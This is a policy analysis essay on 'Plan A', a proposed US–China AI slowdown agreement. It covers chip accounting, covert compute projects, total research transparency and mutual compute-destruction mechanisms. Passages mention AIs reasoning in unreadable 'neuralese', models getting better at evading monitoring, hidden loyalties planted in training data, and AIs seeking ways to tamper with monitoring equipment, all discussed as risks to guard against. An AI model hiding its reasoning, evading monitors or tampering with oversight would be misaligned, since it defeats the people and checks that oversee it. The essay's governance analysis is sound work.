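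A less demanding system might come sooner. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing, sort it by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Their example cuts the share of compute that goes to making AI more capable from 66 percent to 20 percent. They argue that the basic version wouldn't be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor. That would be accurate enough to confirm a cut of this size but far too loose to verify a ban on training, since 6 percent of a large company's chips is many times the amount Plan A aims to leave outside the system, which is 0.1 percent of chips worldwide.

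## Hidden AI projects and how long the agreement can last

Inspectors can't check a data centre that nobody has declared. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander considers a worst case in which a government signs the deal, hides 1.5 percent of the chips and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. If that is right, the countries that keep to the deal have about ten years to solve alignment, but if a hidden project could get there much sooner, the deal mostly helps whoever cheats.

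### How many chips could go missing

Inspectors would estimate the number of hidden chips by taking the number that chip companies have made and subtracting those they can count in declared data centres or trace through sales records. The remainder would be broken, lost or hidden.

In its supplement on covert AI projects, the AI Futures Project models a Chinese government that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates that China could get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's compute this way (an 80 percent interval) without giving a competent American government unambiguous evidence. The 1.5 percent in Alexander's account is therefore closer to a bad case than to a central estimate.

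The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, and 1.5 percent of that is three million. The number is smaller in the branch that follows a covert Chinese project: about 500,000, or 0.25 percent, according to a comment by one of the authors under the AI Futures Project's launch post. That hardware would still be worth $5 billion at the scenario's prices.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) provides a rough independent check. By its count, researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. They could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. That million is 5 percent of the total, more than three times the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.5 percent. Governments with access to Nvidia's and TSMC's records should do better, but they would have to find about 700,000 of the missing million to reach 98.5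 percent. Even so, one project is unlikely to own all the missing chips.

Smuggled chips are a particular problem because their sales records are false or incomplete. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that sellers often hid such chips inside large mixed orders. The buyers paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip. A commentary from December, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), says China has $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 330,000 chips. This is slightly more than 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million, so China's smuggled chips alone could use up the AI Futures Project's whole allowance for missing ones.

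The total is uncertain, partly because investigators can count the same chip twice, once when it leaves the legal supply chain and again when a dealer resells it in China. Epoch AI thinks some chips were probably double-counted this way. The Chinese government may also be involved. Ilie (2026), in *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia*, describes a secret campaign by China's spy agency to help companies get advanced chips.

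These cases come from a period when China had strong reasons to evade American controls. Under Plan A, China would have agreed to the rules, and its officials would help count the chips. But companies that declared smuggled chips would be admitting to having them, so the deal would probably need an amnesty.

### Where to put them

Electricity use alone might not give a hidden data centre away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power needed for 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so half a million would need about 650. But performance per watt has been improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and if that continues, chips made in 2028 will be about 17 times as efficient as the H100, which came out in 2022. The covert project could then match half a million H100s using less than 40 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce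 more than that, and about 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity above 10 megawatts in 2023.

Governments would also rely on spies, whistleblowers and interviews with chip engineers. *How to Catch a GPU* rates a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult to conceal but can't rule one out. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), putting a site of that size under the sea is technically feasible but makes sense only for a government that cares more about concealment than cost. A converted mine with its own power supply would be much easier to maintain, and the builders could disguise the construction as ordinary mining.

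### How much a lack of compute slows a project

Larsen says the group's best guess is that an intelligence explosion would be six times slower with a tenth of the compute, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

The slowdown is less than tenfold because better software can partly make up for missing hardware. In the group's model, an AI company divides its compute between experiments, automated researchers and training runs. Its rate of progress depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If the company loses nine tenths of its compute, progress at first slows tenfold. But its software keeps improving, so it regains some speed. It never regains all of it, because it can run fewer experiments and because, with less compute, it needs better software to reach the same capability, which requires harder discoveries.

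With some simplification, having *k* times less compute slows a project by a factor of *k* to the power of (*a* + *b*)/(1 + *b*), where *a* measures how strongly research depends on compute and *b* measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If improvements never became harder to find, *b* would be zero and the slowdown would be *k* to the power of *a*. If they became harder to find extremely quickly, the slowdown would approach *k*. The group estimates that a tenfold cut in compute slows a project sixfold, which implies an exponent of about 0.78.

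The group's estimate is for a tenfold cut in compute, so applying it to a hidden project is an extrapolation, and *a* may change over a larger range. A project with 1.5 percent of the compute has about 67 times less, which would slow it by a factor of about 26 (67^0.78). The ends of the group's interval give factors of roughly 10 and 45. The table shows how long the hidden project's takeoff would last, depending on how long it would have lasted at full speed.

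| Takeoff at full speed | Slowed 10 times | Slowed 26 times | Slowed 45 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 13 years | 22.5 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 26 years | 45 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 52 years | 90 years |

All but one of these results are at least a decade. However, the calculation compares the hidden chips with all the compute in the world, and no single company would have that much in a race. If the leading company had a fifth of it, that would be only 13 times as much as a hidden project with 1.5 percent, and the project would be slowed by a factor of between seven and eight. A one-year takeoff would then take less than a decade. If the project had 0.25 percent of the world's compute, the leader would have 80 times as much, and the slowdown would be a factor of about 30. Plan A's estimate of more than a decade looks much safer if inspectors keep the hidden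 share well below 1.5 percent.

In the scenario's covert branch, the hidden project is also slowed less than the simple formula predicts. A reader worked out that the project reaches superintelligence around 2044, and asked why it needs more than ten years to do the one year of work left in 2030. An author replied that the main reason is a lack of compute. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research in 2029, so the project has 200 times less compute than the whole industry. By the formula, that would make its progress about 60 times slower, but the branch implies it is only about 14 times slower. The difference may come from ideas the project gets from everyone else, which the author called another important factor.

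### What could shorten the decade

Stealing a model's weights would save a hidden project most of the work of developing one. Suppose a spy copies an expert-level model in 2035. The project has too few chips to train such a model quickly, but it has enough to run many copies, which can start doing AI research at once. Larsen calls it "somewhat loadbearing" that governments can eventually agree on whether they can prevent such thefts. In the scenario, the Consortium becomes confident that it can prevent them before training resumes in January 2030. If it clearly weren't confident, it could extend the pause. The choice would be harder if American experts thought the data centres were secure and Chinese experts didn't.

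A hidden project can also learn from models without stealing them. In distillation, developers train one model to imitate the answers of a stronger one, which requires access to the stronger model but not to its weights. Plan A would monitor how people use AI and make models refuse requests in high-risk areas, but Larsen wants better ways to limit how much a project could gain. Theft or distillation would let a project start from the level of the most capable model it can copy, though neither would by itself take the project further. Plan A keeps raising that level until the mid-2030s.

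The risk from hidden projects also depends on when the deal begins. The AI Futures Project is fairly comfortable with a deal that begins a year before AI can fully automate coding, as it does in the scenario. They would worry much more if it began deep into an intelligence explosion, because a cheater could then hide chips along with AIs that already do most of the research. By their forecasts from November 2026, a deal signed in 2029 would come after their preferred starting point.

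A hidden project would also have to cope with its chips wearing out. A commenter under the launch post pointed out that AI chips mostly seem to break after about five years of use. A project that needs fourteen years would have to keep a lot of spares, run its chips gently or find new ones while auditors watched the factories. A secret chip factory would probably be harder to hide than a data centre, because making chips takes thousands of steps and many suppliers. It is conceivable, though, since Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the type of machine that prints the most advanced chips.

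The same commenter put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project above 70 percent. The authors also think detection is very likely, but they are less sure. By 2040 in the scenario, the countries are confident that no covert project exists, partly because they can question people using reliable lie detectors. One author thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that such lie detectors will exist by then. Larsen says many people on the team had different intuitions about covert projects during the writing, and they are still very uncertain.

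### A more efficient algorithm

One common estimate is that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do, so half a million hidden H100s would have the raw computing power of about half a million brains. Nobody knows how to use chips as efficiently as the brain uses its neurons, but the comparison suggests today's AI methods may be far from the best possible.

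One critic in the launch discussion thinks researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. Limits on data centres would then do little to prevent it. The critic wants governments to restrict AI knowledge much as the United States has restricted military radar technology since the Second World War. Only people with security clearances would learn about advanced methods, and spreading them would be a serious crime.

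Plan A tries to slow algorithmic research by favouring bigger training runs. Companies also have less reason to look for clever algorithms if they must publish them. Plan A accepts that some algorithmic progress will happen anyway, since researchers probably can't solve alignment without it.

The critic proposes keeping research secret and placing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Both governments would then learn of a breakthrough, and each could secretly use it on a few hidden chips. Asked about this, the critic still put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 percent, and defended secrecy mainly as a way to delay a breakthrough. One of the scenario's authors was open to stricter limits if governments would support them, but worried that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

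The likelihood of such a breakthrough depends partly on a question that Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* raises, which is whether the best improvements already work on small models or show their benefits only with a lot of compute. If they need a lot of compute, most of the people who could find them would be working in data centres that inspectors already monitor. A defender of Plan A guesses that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

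Even if that guess is right, the remaining 10 percent could include the discovery the critic fears. Plan A would also make such a discovery more dangerous in one respect, because the world would have far more chips to run the algorithm on than if governments had limited compute and let algorithms improve. Plan A does not fully solve this problem, and its best defence is that a shorter agreement gives researchers less time to find the algorithm.

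### Why ten years and not fifty

The longer the agreement needs to last, the more likely it is to fail along the way. AI 2040: Plan A estimates a 48 percent chance that the deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is constant, that is about 6 percent a year, and the chance that the deal avoids both outcomes is 52 percent after ten years, 27 percent after twenty and less than 4 percent after fifty.

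Real treaties don't fail at a constant rate, and the two that Alexander cites failed in different ways. Inspectors stopped visiting bases under New START, the last of the START treaties, in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They never went back, even while the treaty was still in force, and Russia suspended its participation three years later. A similar gap in Plan A would give a government years to hide new chips. The Iran nuclear deal failed after a change of president. Donald Trump, who had opposed it as a candidate, withdrew the United States in 2018. A deal that runs from 2029 to 2040 has to survive at least the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036.

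Hidden projects also limit how long the pause can last. In the scenario's covert branch, the secret project reaches superintelligence around 2044. The scenario allows only five years for the pause at expert-level AI, so the rest of the world finishes first. Alexander, however, describes the pause as lasting about ten years, which would take it from 2035 to 2045. If researchers needed all ten, they might finish a year after the secret project.

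Cheaper hardware is a slower problem, but it gets worse for as long as the agreement lasts. One commenter's rule of thumb is that hardware and software each improve by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. With hardware improvements alone, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost between $1 million and $10 million after ten years. After fifty years, even the slower rate would cut the cost to ten cents. A price that low is a good reason to doubt that the trend would last fifty years, but far less progress would still make a hidden training run cheap.

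Ordinary computers don't yet offer much of a way around the agreement. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the Plan A team estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise in secret. The largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. But if algorithms became a hundred times more efficient, training the same model would take only 0.05 to 0.1 percent of the world's phones and computers.

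A plan of about ten years fits within these limits, but with little margin. The agreement has roughly even odds of lasting that long, a hidden project probably needs more time, and dangerous training still requires a large data centre. After fifty years, the agreement would probably have ended and a hidden project would have had several times as long as it needed. Alexander would drop the deadline once people had AIs they could trust to guard against coups and nuclear war. If those AIs wanted until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, he would give them that long.

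Some critics think time would help in any case. The commenter who raised chip wear hopes that in a hundred years the great powers could be as friendly as France and Germany are now, and would rather restart AI development then. Another argues that hidden compute could shrink during a long halt if governments also banned research into better chips. Old chips would wear out, intelligence agencies would keep looking, and each change of staff would bring in someone who might talk. This is a reasonable objection to assuming that the risk from hidden projects only grows with time. It applies better to a halt than to Plan A, which keeps building new chips every year and has to prevent any from going missing.

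## Publishing all AI research

Total research transparency would give a hidden project most of what other researchers discover. The AI Futures Project accepts this because it worries more about governments regulating AI badly than about secret projects. Its supplement, *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, says the main reason for openness is that governments and companies would make better decisions, and the second is that both would find it harder to abuse their power.

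### What companies would publish

Under the plan, companies train models and run experiments on guarded campuses. Several companies own data centres on each campus, and American and Chinese auditors make sure each data centre logs its activity. The logs go into two databases. One contains the code, the prompts and the reasoning that AIs write out as they work. The other contains the model weights, the models' internal signals as they run, and some of the training data and settings. Nobody, including the companies' own researchers, may look inside the second database.

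Anyone may request material from the first database, and whatever leaves the campus also goes into a free public archive. People could follow a training run as it happens, or have an AI read the internal records and write a report on one area of research. They could also rent chips on the campus and experiment on half-trained models, with the same access as company staff. Cotra notes that this includes fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further to change its behaviour).

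To stop thieves from copying the weights, the campus sends out only about 1 megabyte a second, and people bid for shares of this in a continuous auction. That is roughly 500 pages of text a second, which is plenty for publishing algorithms. The cap probably works only in combination with the auction and a research archive that anyone can read. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take under 12 days to copy over the whole connection, or a little over three years over 1 percent of it. But the thief would have to outbid everyone else and disguise the weights as ordinary research in the archive.

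### How private customers' conversations would be

The privacy rules depend on what people use AI for. AIs that do AI research run on the campuses under the tightest controls. AIs that build robots or chip-making equipment, or do research relevant to engineered pandemics, run in ordinary inference data centres, but operators must keep records of what these AIs do. Guards carry the records to the campuses for safety researchers to study. For chatbots and most business uses, operators may delete conversations immediately.

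However, only models behind the frontier qualify for full deletion. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan caps use with full deletion at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. It allows another 100 million with probabilistic deletion and 100 billion with no deletion. Once the world had that many chips, about one in a million would offer customers full privacy. The essay warns that governments could then read almost anything in an economy that runs on AI.

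Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be even worse under Plans B, C and D, and that Plan A would still work reasonably well with a much larger share of private use. If so, raising the cap could remove much of the objection.

### What outsiders can see in 2026

Cotra led METR's Frontier Risk Report, a May 2026 study of the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. METR had to show in advance that every question was relevant to this risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose.

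For months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When the group could talk to more of its peers, they raised a range of considerations it had missed. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. In METR's first test of a company's defences from the inside, only one employee knew what was going on. According to Cotra, he spent three weeks trying not to reveal anything in meetings with his manager.

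Companies disclose some of their mistakes. Several have reported accidentally training on their models' written reasoning. This could teach a model to write what its trainers want to read, which would make its real plans harder to spot. If the training code had been public, outsiders might have noticed the mistake sooner.

METR also complained about access in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which a commenter quotes under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Evaluators need to know whether a model is behaving better or only getting better at evading monitoring. METR wrote that ordinary tests before release can't determine this, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

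Governments can be just as secretive. The AI Futures Project points out that the US executive branch can use export controls to block a model's release without showing the public how it decided or whether the model was more dangerous than competing models.

Cotra thinks total transparency would make rules much easier to enforce, because outsiders could see whether a company was complying. Regulators wouldn't need to define every edge case in advance. If a company broke the spirit of a rule, researchers at rival companies would have the expertise and the motive to say so.

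### Less reason to race

Kokotajlo drew a diagram of how transparency would help achieve Plan A's two main goals, keeping control of AI and preventing extreme concentrations of power. The supplement says the diagram is biased towards the benefits of transparency.

One set of arrows concerns racing. AI companies now compete largely through secret algorithms, so each has a strong incentive to find more of them. The supplement's example is "neuralese", in which AIs reason in internal signals that people can't read. Many researchers would be sorry to lose readable reasoning, but each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a rival does it first. Under total transparency, a company would see any serious attempt by a rival and would have to share its own results immediately. Developing neuralese would make its AI harder to monitor, and its competitors would get the same advantage. All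 four companies in METR's study said they didn't use such designs, but outsiders currently can't verify this.

A commenter under the launch post, *AI 2040 Plan A*, thinks this argument neglects the advantage of being first. A company that had worked with a new method for months might use it better than one that had just read about it, although its rivals could have followed that work as it happened.

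Publishing research can also speed it up. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's chatbots, and OpenAI and Anthropic built on it. Publishing all research would weaken the motive to look for better algorithms, but it would also help everyone who kept looking. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger. The AI Futures Project doesn't rely on the weaker motive alone, since the US and Chinese governments would also limit algorithmic progress directly.

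### Outside review

Under Plan A, governments have to decide which new model designs to allow and how much risk to accept. At present, the only experts who have seen the latest evidence work for the companies the rules would restrict. Sharing the evidence with rival companies would help, because they would gladly report a competitor's recklessness, but they would probably all resist industry-wide rules. Publishing all research would let academics and nonprofits write their own risk analyses, and let many more people do alignment research on the latest models.

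In the scenario, a Chinese company reports early progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning on the job. The method could be very valuable, but developers base their safety arguments on studying a model before release, and a model that gained new abilities afterwards would undermine those arguments. Scientists around the world notice the result and argue about it in public. Chinese regulators want to allow the method and American ones want to ban it. After the two presidents bargain and shout at each other, Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too.

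In the scenario, transparency makes the problem visible to everyone, but the outcome still depends on two leaders reaching a deal. The AI Futures Project debated adding more formal procedures and decided against it, though it is open to suggestions.

Total openness could discourage some useful research, because a company that can't hide embarrassing results may avoid the tests most likely to produce them. The supplement calls this problem "safety theater", and the AI Futures Project lists it as one of the main downsides. But outsiders could rent chips on the campuses and run many of those tests themselves, so a company would have trouble avoiding them.

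### Hidden loyalties

In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised, Kokotajlo said that people deserve to know exactly what values companies put into their AIs. He compared this disclosure to the ingredient label on food. If a company secretly trained its model to favour a politician, investigators could find out from the record of its training. The same record would help courts and the public judge disputes between companies and regulators. For example, if a company complained of political persecution, people could check whether its model was more dangerous than its competitors'.

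The supplement's claim that total transparency "basically kills" the threat of hidden loyalties seems too strong. In the discussion of the reply to Krier, Larsen acknowledged that most of the training data would be in the closed database, where only AIs could examine it. A company could hide a loyalty in that data, and the public would have to trust the AIs that search for it. Transparency would still make this harder, because the company would have to hide the loyalty from the auditors' AIs as well as from anyone reading the code.

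Some commenters would rather have the weights than the code. One argued that researchers have more good techniques for examining a finished model than for predicting its behaviour from the training code and data. Another expects this to matter more as companies do more reinforcement learning, because researchers may not be able to tell from the training record how a model will behave in new situations. Plan A would let people experiment on models but not take the weights away, which might meet part of this need if the campuses allow the right kinds of experiment.

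### Dozens of companies at the frontier

The AI Futures Project expects that once dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier, they will compete for customers by offering people firmer control over their AIs. People whose government used AI for propaganda might also turn to a foreign AI for the truth, unless the government blocked it.

Algorithms are only part of the American lead. Cotra points out that another large part is compute, which Plan A also regulates. A company in Brazil could read every training method and still lack the chips to build a frontier model.

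Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, doesn't agree with everything in Plan A but loves its push for transparency and diffusion. In a comment reprinted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he contrasts this with the idea that safety means locking down information and giving frontier models only to companies, governments and chosen partners. His support is notable because the plan would require OpenAI to publish its own methods, but he was speaking for himself, not for the company.

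### Open code, closed weights

Vitalik Buterin has pointed out that Plan A mandates open research, whereas many earlier safety proposals called for secrecy. The scenario describes its policy as closer to "Mandate Open Source" than to a ban. Séb Krier, who works at a leading AI company, finds this description misleading because Plan A would also ban companies from releasing the weights of new frontier models.

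Plan A responds that auditing is the main benefit of open source, and that code is easier to audit than the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Open weights are also easier to misuse. A criminal who has a finished model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes far less compute than training a new model from published code. Criminals could still try to get dangerous answers by renting access on a campus, but the archive would record both the request and the answer.

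Published methods might also help criminals improve open-weight models they already have. The commenter who raised the first-mover objection thinks Plan A wrongly assumes that this couldn't make those models too dangerous. Publication can't be undone, and another commenter would prefer a policy that governments can reverse if it turns out badly. Plan A's main safeguard is to have fewer new algorithms to publish. Regulators would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge libraries of training exercises. Neither measure helps once somebody has published a dangerous method that runs on ordinary hardware.

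### Lost profits

Krier also objects that compulsory publication weakens property rights and gives companies less reason to invent. He would rather spread AI by encouraging people to build and adopt products. He compares a ceiling on AI progress to rent control presented as a way to increase the housing supply.

AI 2040 concedes that Plan A would cut AI companies' profits dramatically in the short run compared with a race. It regards weaker incentives to find new algorithms as a benefit, and expects AIs as capable as the best human experts to spread quickly enough without help. That answers Krier only if one already wants AI research to slow down. Investors who expect smaller profits may also not pay for the enormous data centres that appear later in the scenario. AI 2040 expects AI companies to remain the biggest winners in an economy transformed by AI, which would sustain some of that investment.

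Cotra says total transparency would be very hard to achieve because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, which she calls "Plan A- or B+".

### Help for hidden projects

The supplement compares total transparency with two more secretive systems. In all three, companies can train new models and send the finished weights to secure inference data centres.

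| System | What else leaves the research site | Algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments approve, and the researchers themselves | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors stay inside | About 14% |

AI 2040: Plan A calls these estimates very rough and notes that its writers aren't security experts. If the numbers are about right, filtered transparency gives up most of the public scrutiny and still leaks almost half of the progress, because researchers can remember an algorithm and take it home. To keep most algorithms secret, governments would have to confine the researchers and rely on auditors confined with them. The difficulty of keeping algorithms secret strengthens the case for total transparency.

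Larsen has since written that total transparency isn't "load bearing" and that Plan A could work with a less open system. Companies would then regain some of their reasons to race, and the public would depend more on government auditors. But Greenblatt considers very strong transparency part of the plan's core.

### Restricting research instead

Aaron Scher of MIRI studies the opposite approach, in which governments ban research that makes AI more capable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support such a ban. Eight deal with covert projects, twelve with known organisations that might break the rules, five with the use of declared chips, and three with keeping dangerous AIs and methods from spreading. Scher says five of the 28 aren't verification in the usual sense but would still make countries more confident that others were complying.

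Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the best way to find secret projects. Governments could copy the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known organisations, Scher favours AIs that read code and flag forbidden research without revealing their secrets to inspectors. Inspectors would have to confirm that these AIs checked all the code and that nobody had tricked them.

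MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also suggests monitoring where AI researchers work. Its precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI research, few enough to monitor. If research were illegal and investors left, the total research effort might fall to 1 to 10 percent of its previous level, though Scher calls this speculative.

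Small experiments would be very hard to detect. About half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. That is below the draft treaty's threshold of 16, so a researcher could do similar work on chips that inspectors don't monitor. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and large tests need data centres that inspectors can see. Inspectors could therefore check large training runs for unfamiliar methods, which might reveal secret research.

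The checks would weaken as AIs took over the research. Governments can interview scientists and reward whistleblowers only while people do the work. After that, a hidden project would mainly need chips and a capable model. Scher therefore also considers limiting AIs' ability to do research, for example by capping computer code at 5 percent of their training data. That would probably make them worse at ordinary programming too.

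Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Monitoring scientists' work computers and reviewing their papers before publication would give officials a lot of control over what people may study. Plan A gives governments less power over what researchers can say and lets the public check the reasons for a ban.

But in the continual learning case, Plan A's openness can help hidden projects. They can read the Chinese company's early results while the two presidents are still arguing about whether to ban the method. If officials had reviewed the paper before publication, they could have stopped it from reaching those projects.

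## Mutually assured compute destruction

The world keeps building chips during the slowdown, so Kokotajlo expects that a race restarted after a breakdown would have ten to a hundred times as much compute. He told 80,000 Hours, as an example, that a country a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson compares the extra chips to dry tinder stacked inside a city while a fire burns at the gates. He uses the AI Futures Project's own projections, in which the world's compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and roughly another hundredfold by 2040. He assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

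The 2033 figure is fairly reliable. With the AI Futures Project's range of 3.5 to 8 times for each tenfold change in compute, the year shrinks to between six days and a month. The 2040 figure is much less reliable, because it applies an estimate for one tenfold change four times in a row, and some steps in AI research must happen in sequence, no matter how many chips a company has. But even a month would give governments very little time to react.

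Banned algorithms would accumulate along with compute. The Consortium would prohibit some published algorithms as too dangerous, and a government that left the agreement could use all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion, and any of them might start one for fear that someone else was about to.

### How the shutdown would work

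The AI Futures Project's solution is to make sure most of the new chips don't outlast the agreement. In its words, humanity "intentionally enters a regime of mutually assured compute destruction".

The American data centres in Mongolia are within easy reach of China's army, and the Chinese ones in Canada are within reach of America's. As Kokotajlo describes it, the chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running. If China stops sending them, the American chips in Mongolia stop working, and the United States can shut down the Chinese chips in Canada the same way.

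If the codes fail, perhaps because someone tampered with the chips, the rival can send in troops. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy their own chips before the troops reach them, to keep the rival from capturing any. This would still be a frightening crisis, but he thinks it would be less likely to start a world war than Chinese missile strikes on data centres just outside Washington.

He would use both methods because each has its doubters. Some people told the group that no American government would build its data centres in Mongolia. Others thought politicians would distrust a technical switch that hackers might get around, and would prefer a simple method that soldiers could carry out.

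*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, defends the seemingly perverse choice of sites so close to the rival. If the data centres were further away, their owner would be more likely to fight for them and might keep them. The rival might also decide that an attack was too much trouble. An owner that cannot defend a site has a good reason to destroy the chips and leave.

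Each country would keep a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", which both sides agree to leave alone if the deal ends. *AI 2040: Plan A* suggests dividing these chips roughly in proportion to each country's compute before the deal. The stockpiles could also include large numbers of specialised chips that can run only a safer model built into their hardware.

### What each side would lose

If the world's compute grows a hundredfold by 2033, governments would have to destroy 99 percent of it to leave only the original amount. By 2040, that share would rise to 99.99 percent.

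The loss would also change the balance between the two countries. According to Davidson, America has 35 percent of the world's compute in the scenario's 2040, China has 20 percent and other countries have the rest. America has 80 percent of the compute in cold storage and China has 8 percent. America would therefore go from having less than twice as much compute as China to having ten times as much.

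These losses are supposed to deter cheating. A government that starts an intelligence explosion risks losing the chips it needs to finish, and everything else in its economy that runs on them. The government that punishes it should expect to lose its own data centres in return. Kokotajlo wants the punisher to lose this much, because otherwise presidents might threaten each other's compute over a tariff. He thinks they would accept such losses only to stop something that frightened them even more.

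The name comes from mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither nuclear power would attack because the other could strike back. Davidson argues that the comparison counts against Plan A. Fear of retaliation usefully discourages a nuclear attack, but under Plan A it could discourage China from destroying American data centres after America had cheated, so America would get away with it.

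Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a more direct predecessor to Plan A, mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states respond to a rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz treats Plan A's arrangement as a version of this. The earlier proposal doesn't depend on countries first agreeing to make their data centres vulnerable. A country that sabotaged a rival also wouldn't automatically lose its own chips, so it might be more willing to act. But it would be attacking sites on the rival's home territory, which is the kind of escalation Plan A tries to avoid.

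### When the extra chips make things worse

Davidson's criticism is stronger if AI would be less dangerous without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were 99 percent likely to kill everyone anyway, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make matters worse. But suppose a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent. Plan A would end the shortage, so a failed agreement could cause an explosion that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

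Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the deal fails and leaves the new data centres intact, and a 5 percent risk of extinction otherwise. In the pessimistic case, such a failure means certain extinction, but Plan A still reduces the overall risk from 99 percent to about 29 percent. In the optimistic case, if such a failure carries a 60 percent risk of extinction, Plan A increases the overall risk from 10 percent to about 19 percent. It would do net harm in that case if the chance of such a failure were above about 9 percent. Only the 99 and 10 percent figures are Davidson's, but the example shows how two people could agree on how likely the deal is to fail and still disagree about whether Plan A is a good idea.

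The authors are much closer to the pessimistic case. *Five counterintuitive insights*, by one of them, puts the chance of a great future at 20 percent without a slowdown and 95 percent with ten years of well-executed Plan A. It concedes that if the deal broke down and countries raced with the extra chips, the result could easily be worse than never having slowed down.

Plan A can tolerate a few hidden chips because AI research is slow without much compute. But the more research depends on compute, the more a hundredfold increase in compute would speed up a race after the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo argues in the plan's favour that anyone who thinks a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's big companies to do it in a few months, and so should worry even more about having no deal.

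### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

If America secretly began an intelligence explosion in its Mongolian data centres, China would have to notice before it could respond. Davidson thinks a delay of several days could be too long, because by then the explosion might be over, or the Americans might have copied the new model's weights and algorithms to somewhere safe. They could then lose the data centres and still have a decisive head start in rebuilding.

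Kokotajlo's answer is total research transparency. A company audited once a month could cheat between visits, whereas public logs let rival companies and governments watch the work as it happens. This should help a lot against a company that cheats openly or carelessly, but less if the cheater has tampered with the monitoring equipment. By the mid-2030s, a government could have millions of expert-level AIs looking for a way to do that. Davidson proposes that AI developers everywhere block their models from looking for ways to tamper with the equipment, but admits this would be tricky because people strengthening it also need to look for its weaknesses.

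China then has to act quickly, because the Americans might have disabled the shutdown mechanism and be ready to fly in troops. Davidson suggests forbidding American forces from operating anywhere near Mongolia and Chinese forces from operating anywhere near Canada. A third power makes this harder. If Europe caught up and put some data centres near America and others near China, neither country alone could destroy all of Europe's compute. America would have to rely on China to destroy the data centres near China, and China and Europe could even plan an intelligence explosion together.

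Davidson worries most that China would have the means to act but choose not to. Acting would cause certain and immediate economic damage, while the danger from the American AI would still be a matter of opinion. Destroying the data centres also wouldn't help China win the race, since it would restore America's ten-to-one advantage in compute. China's leaders would need to believe strongly, and keep believing for ten years, that a fast intelligence explosion might end in an AI takeover.

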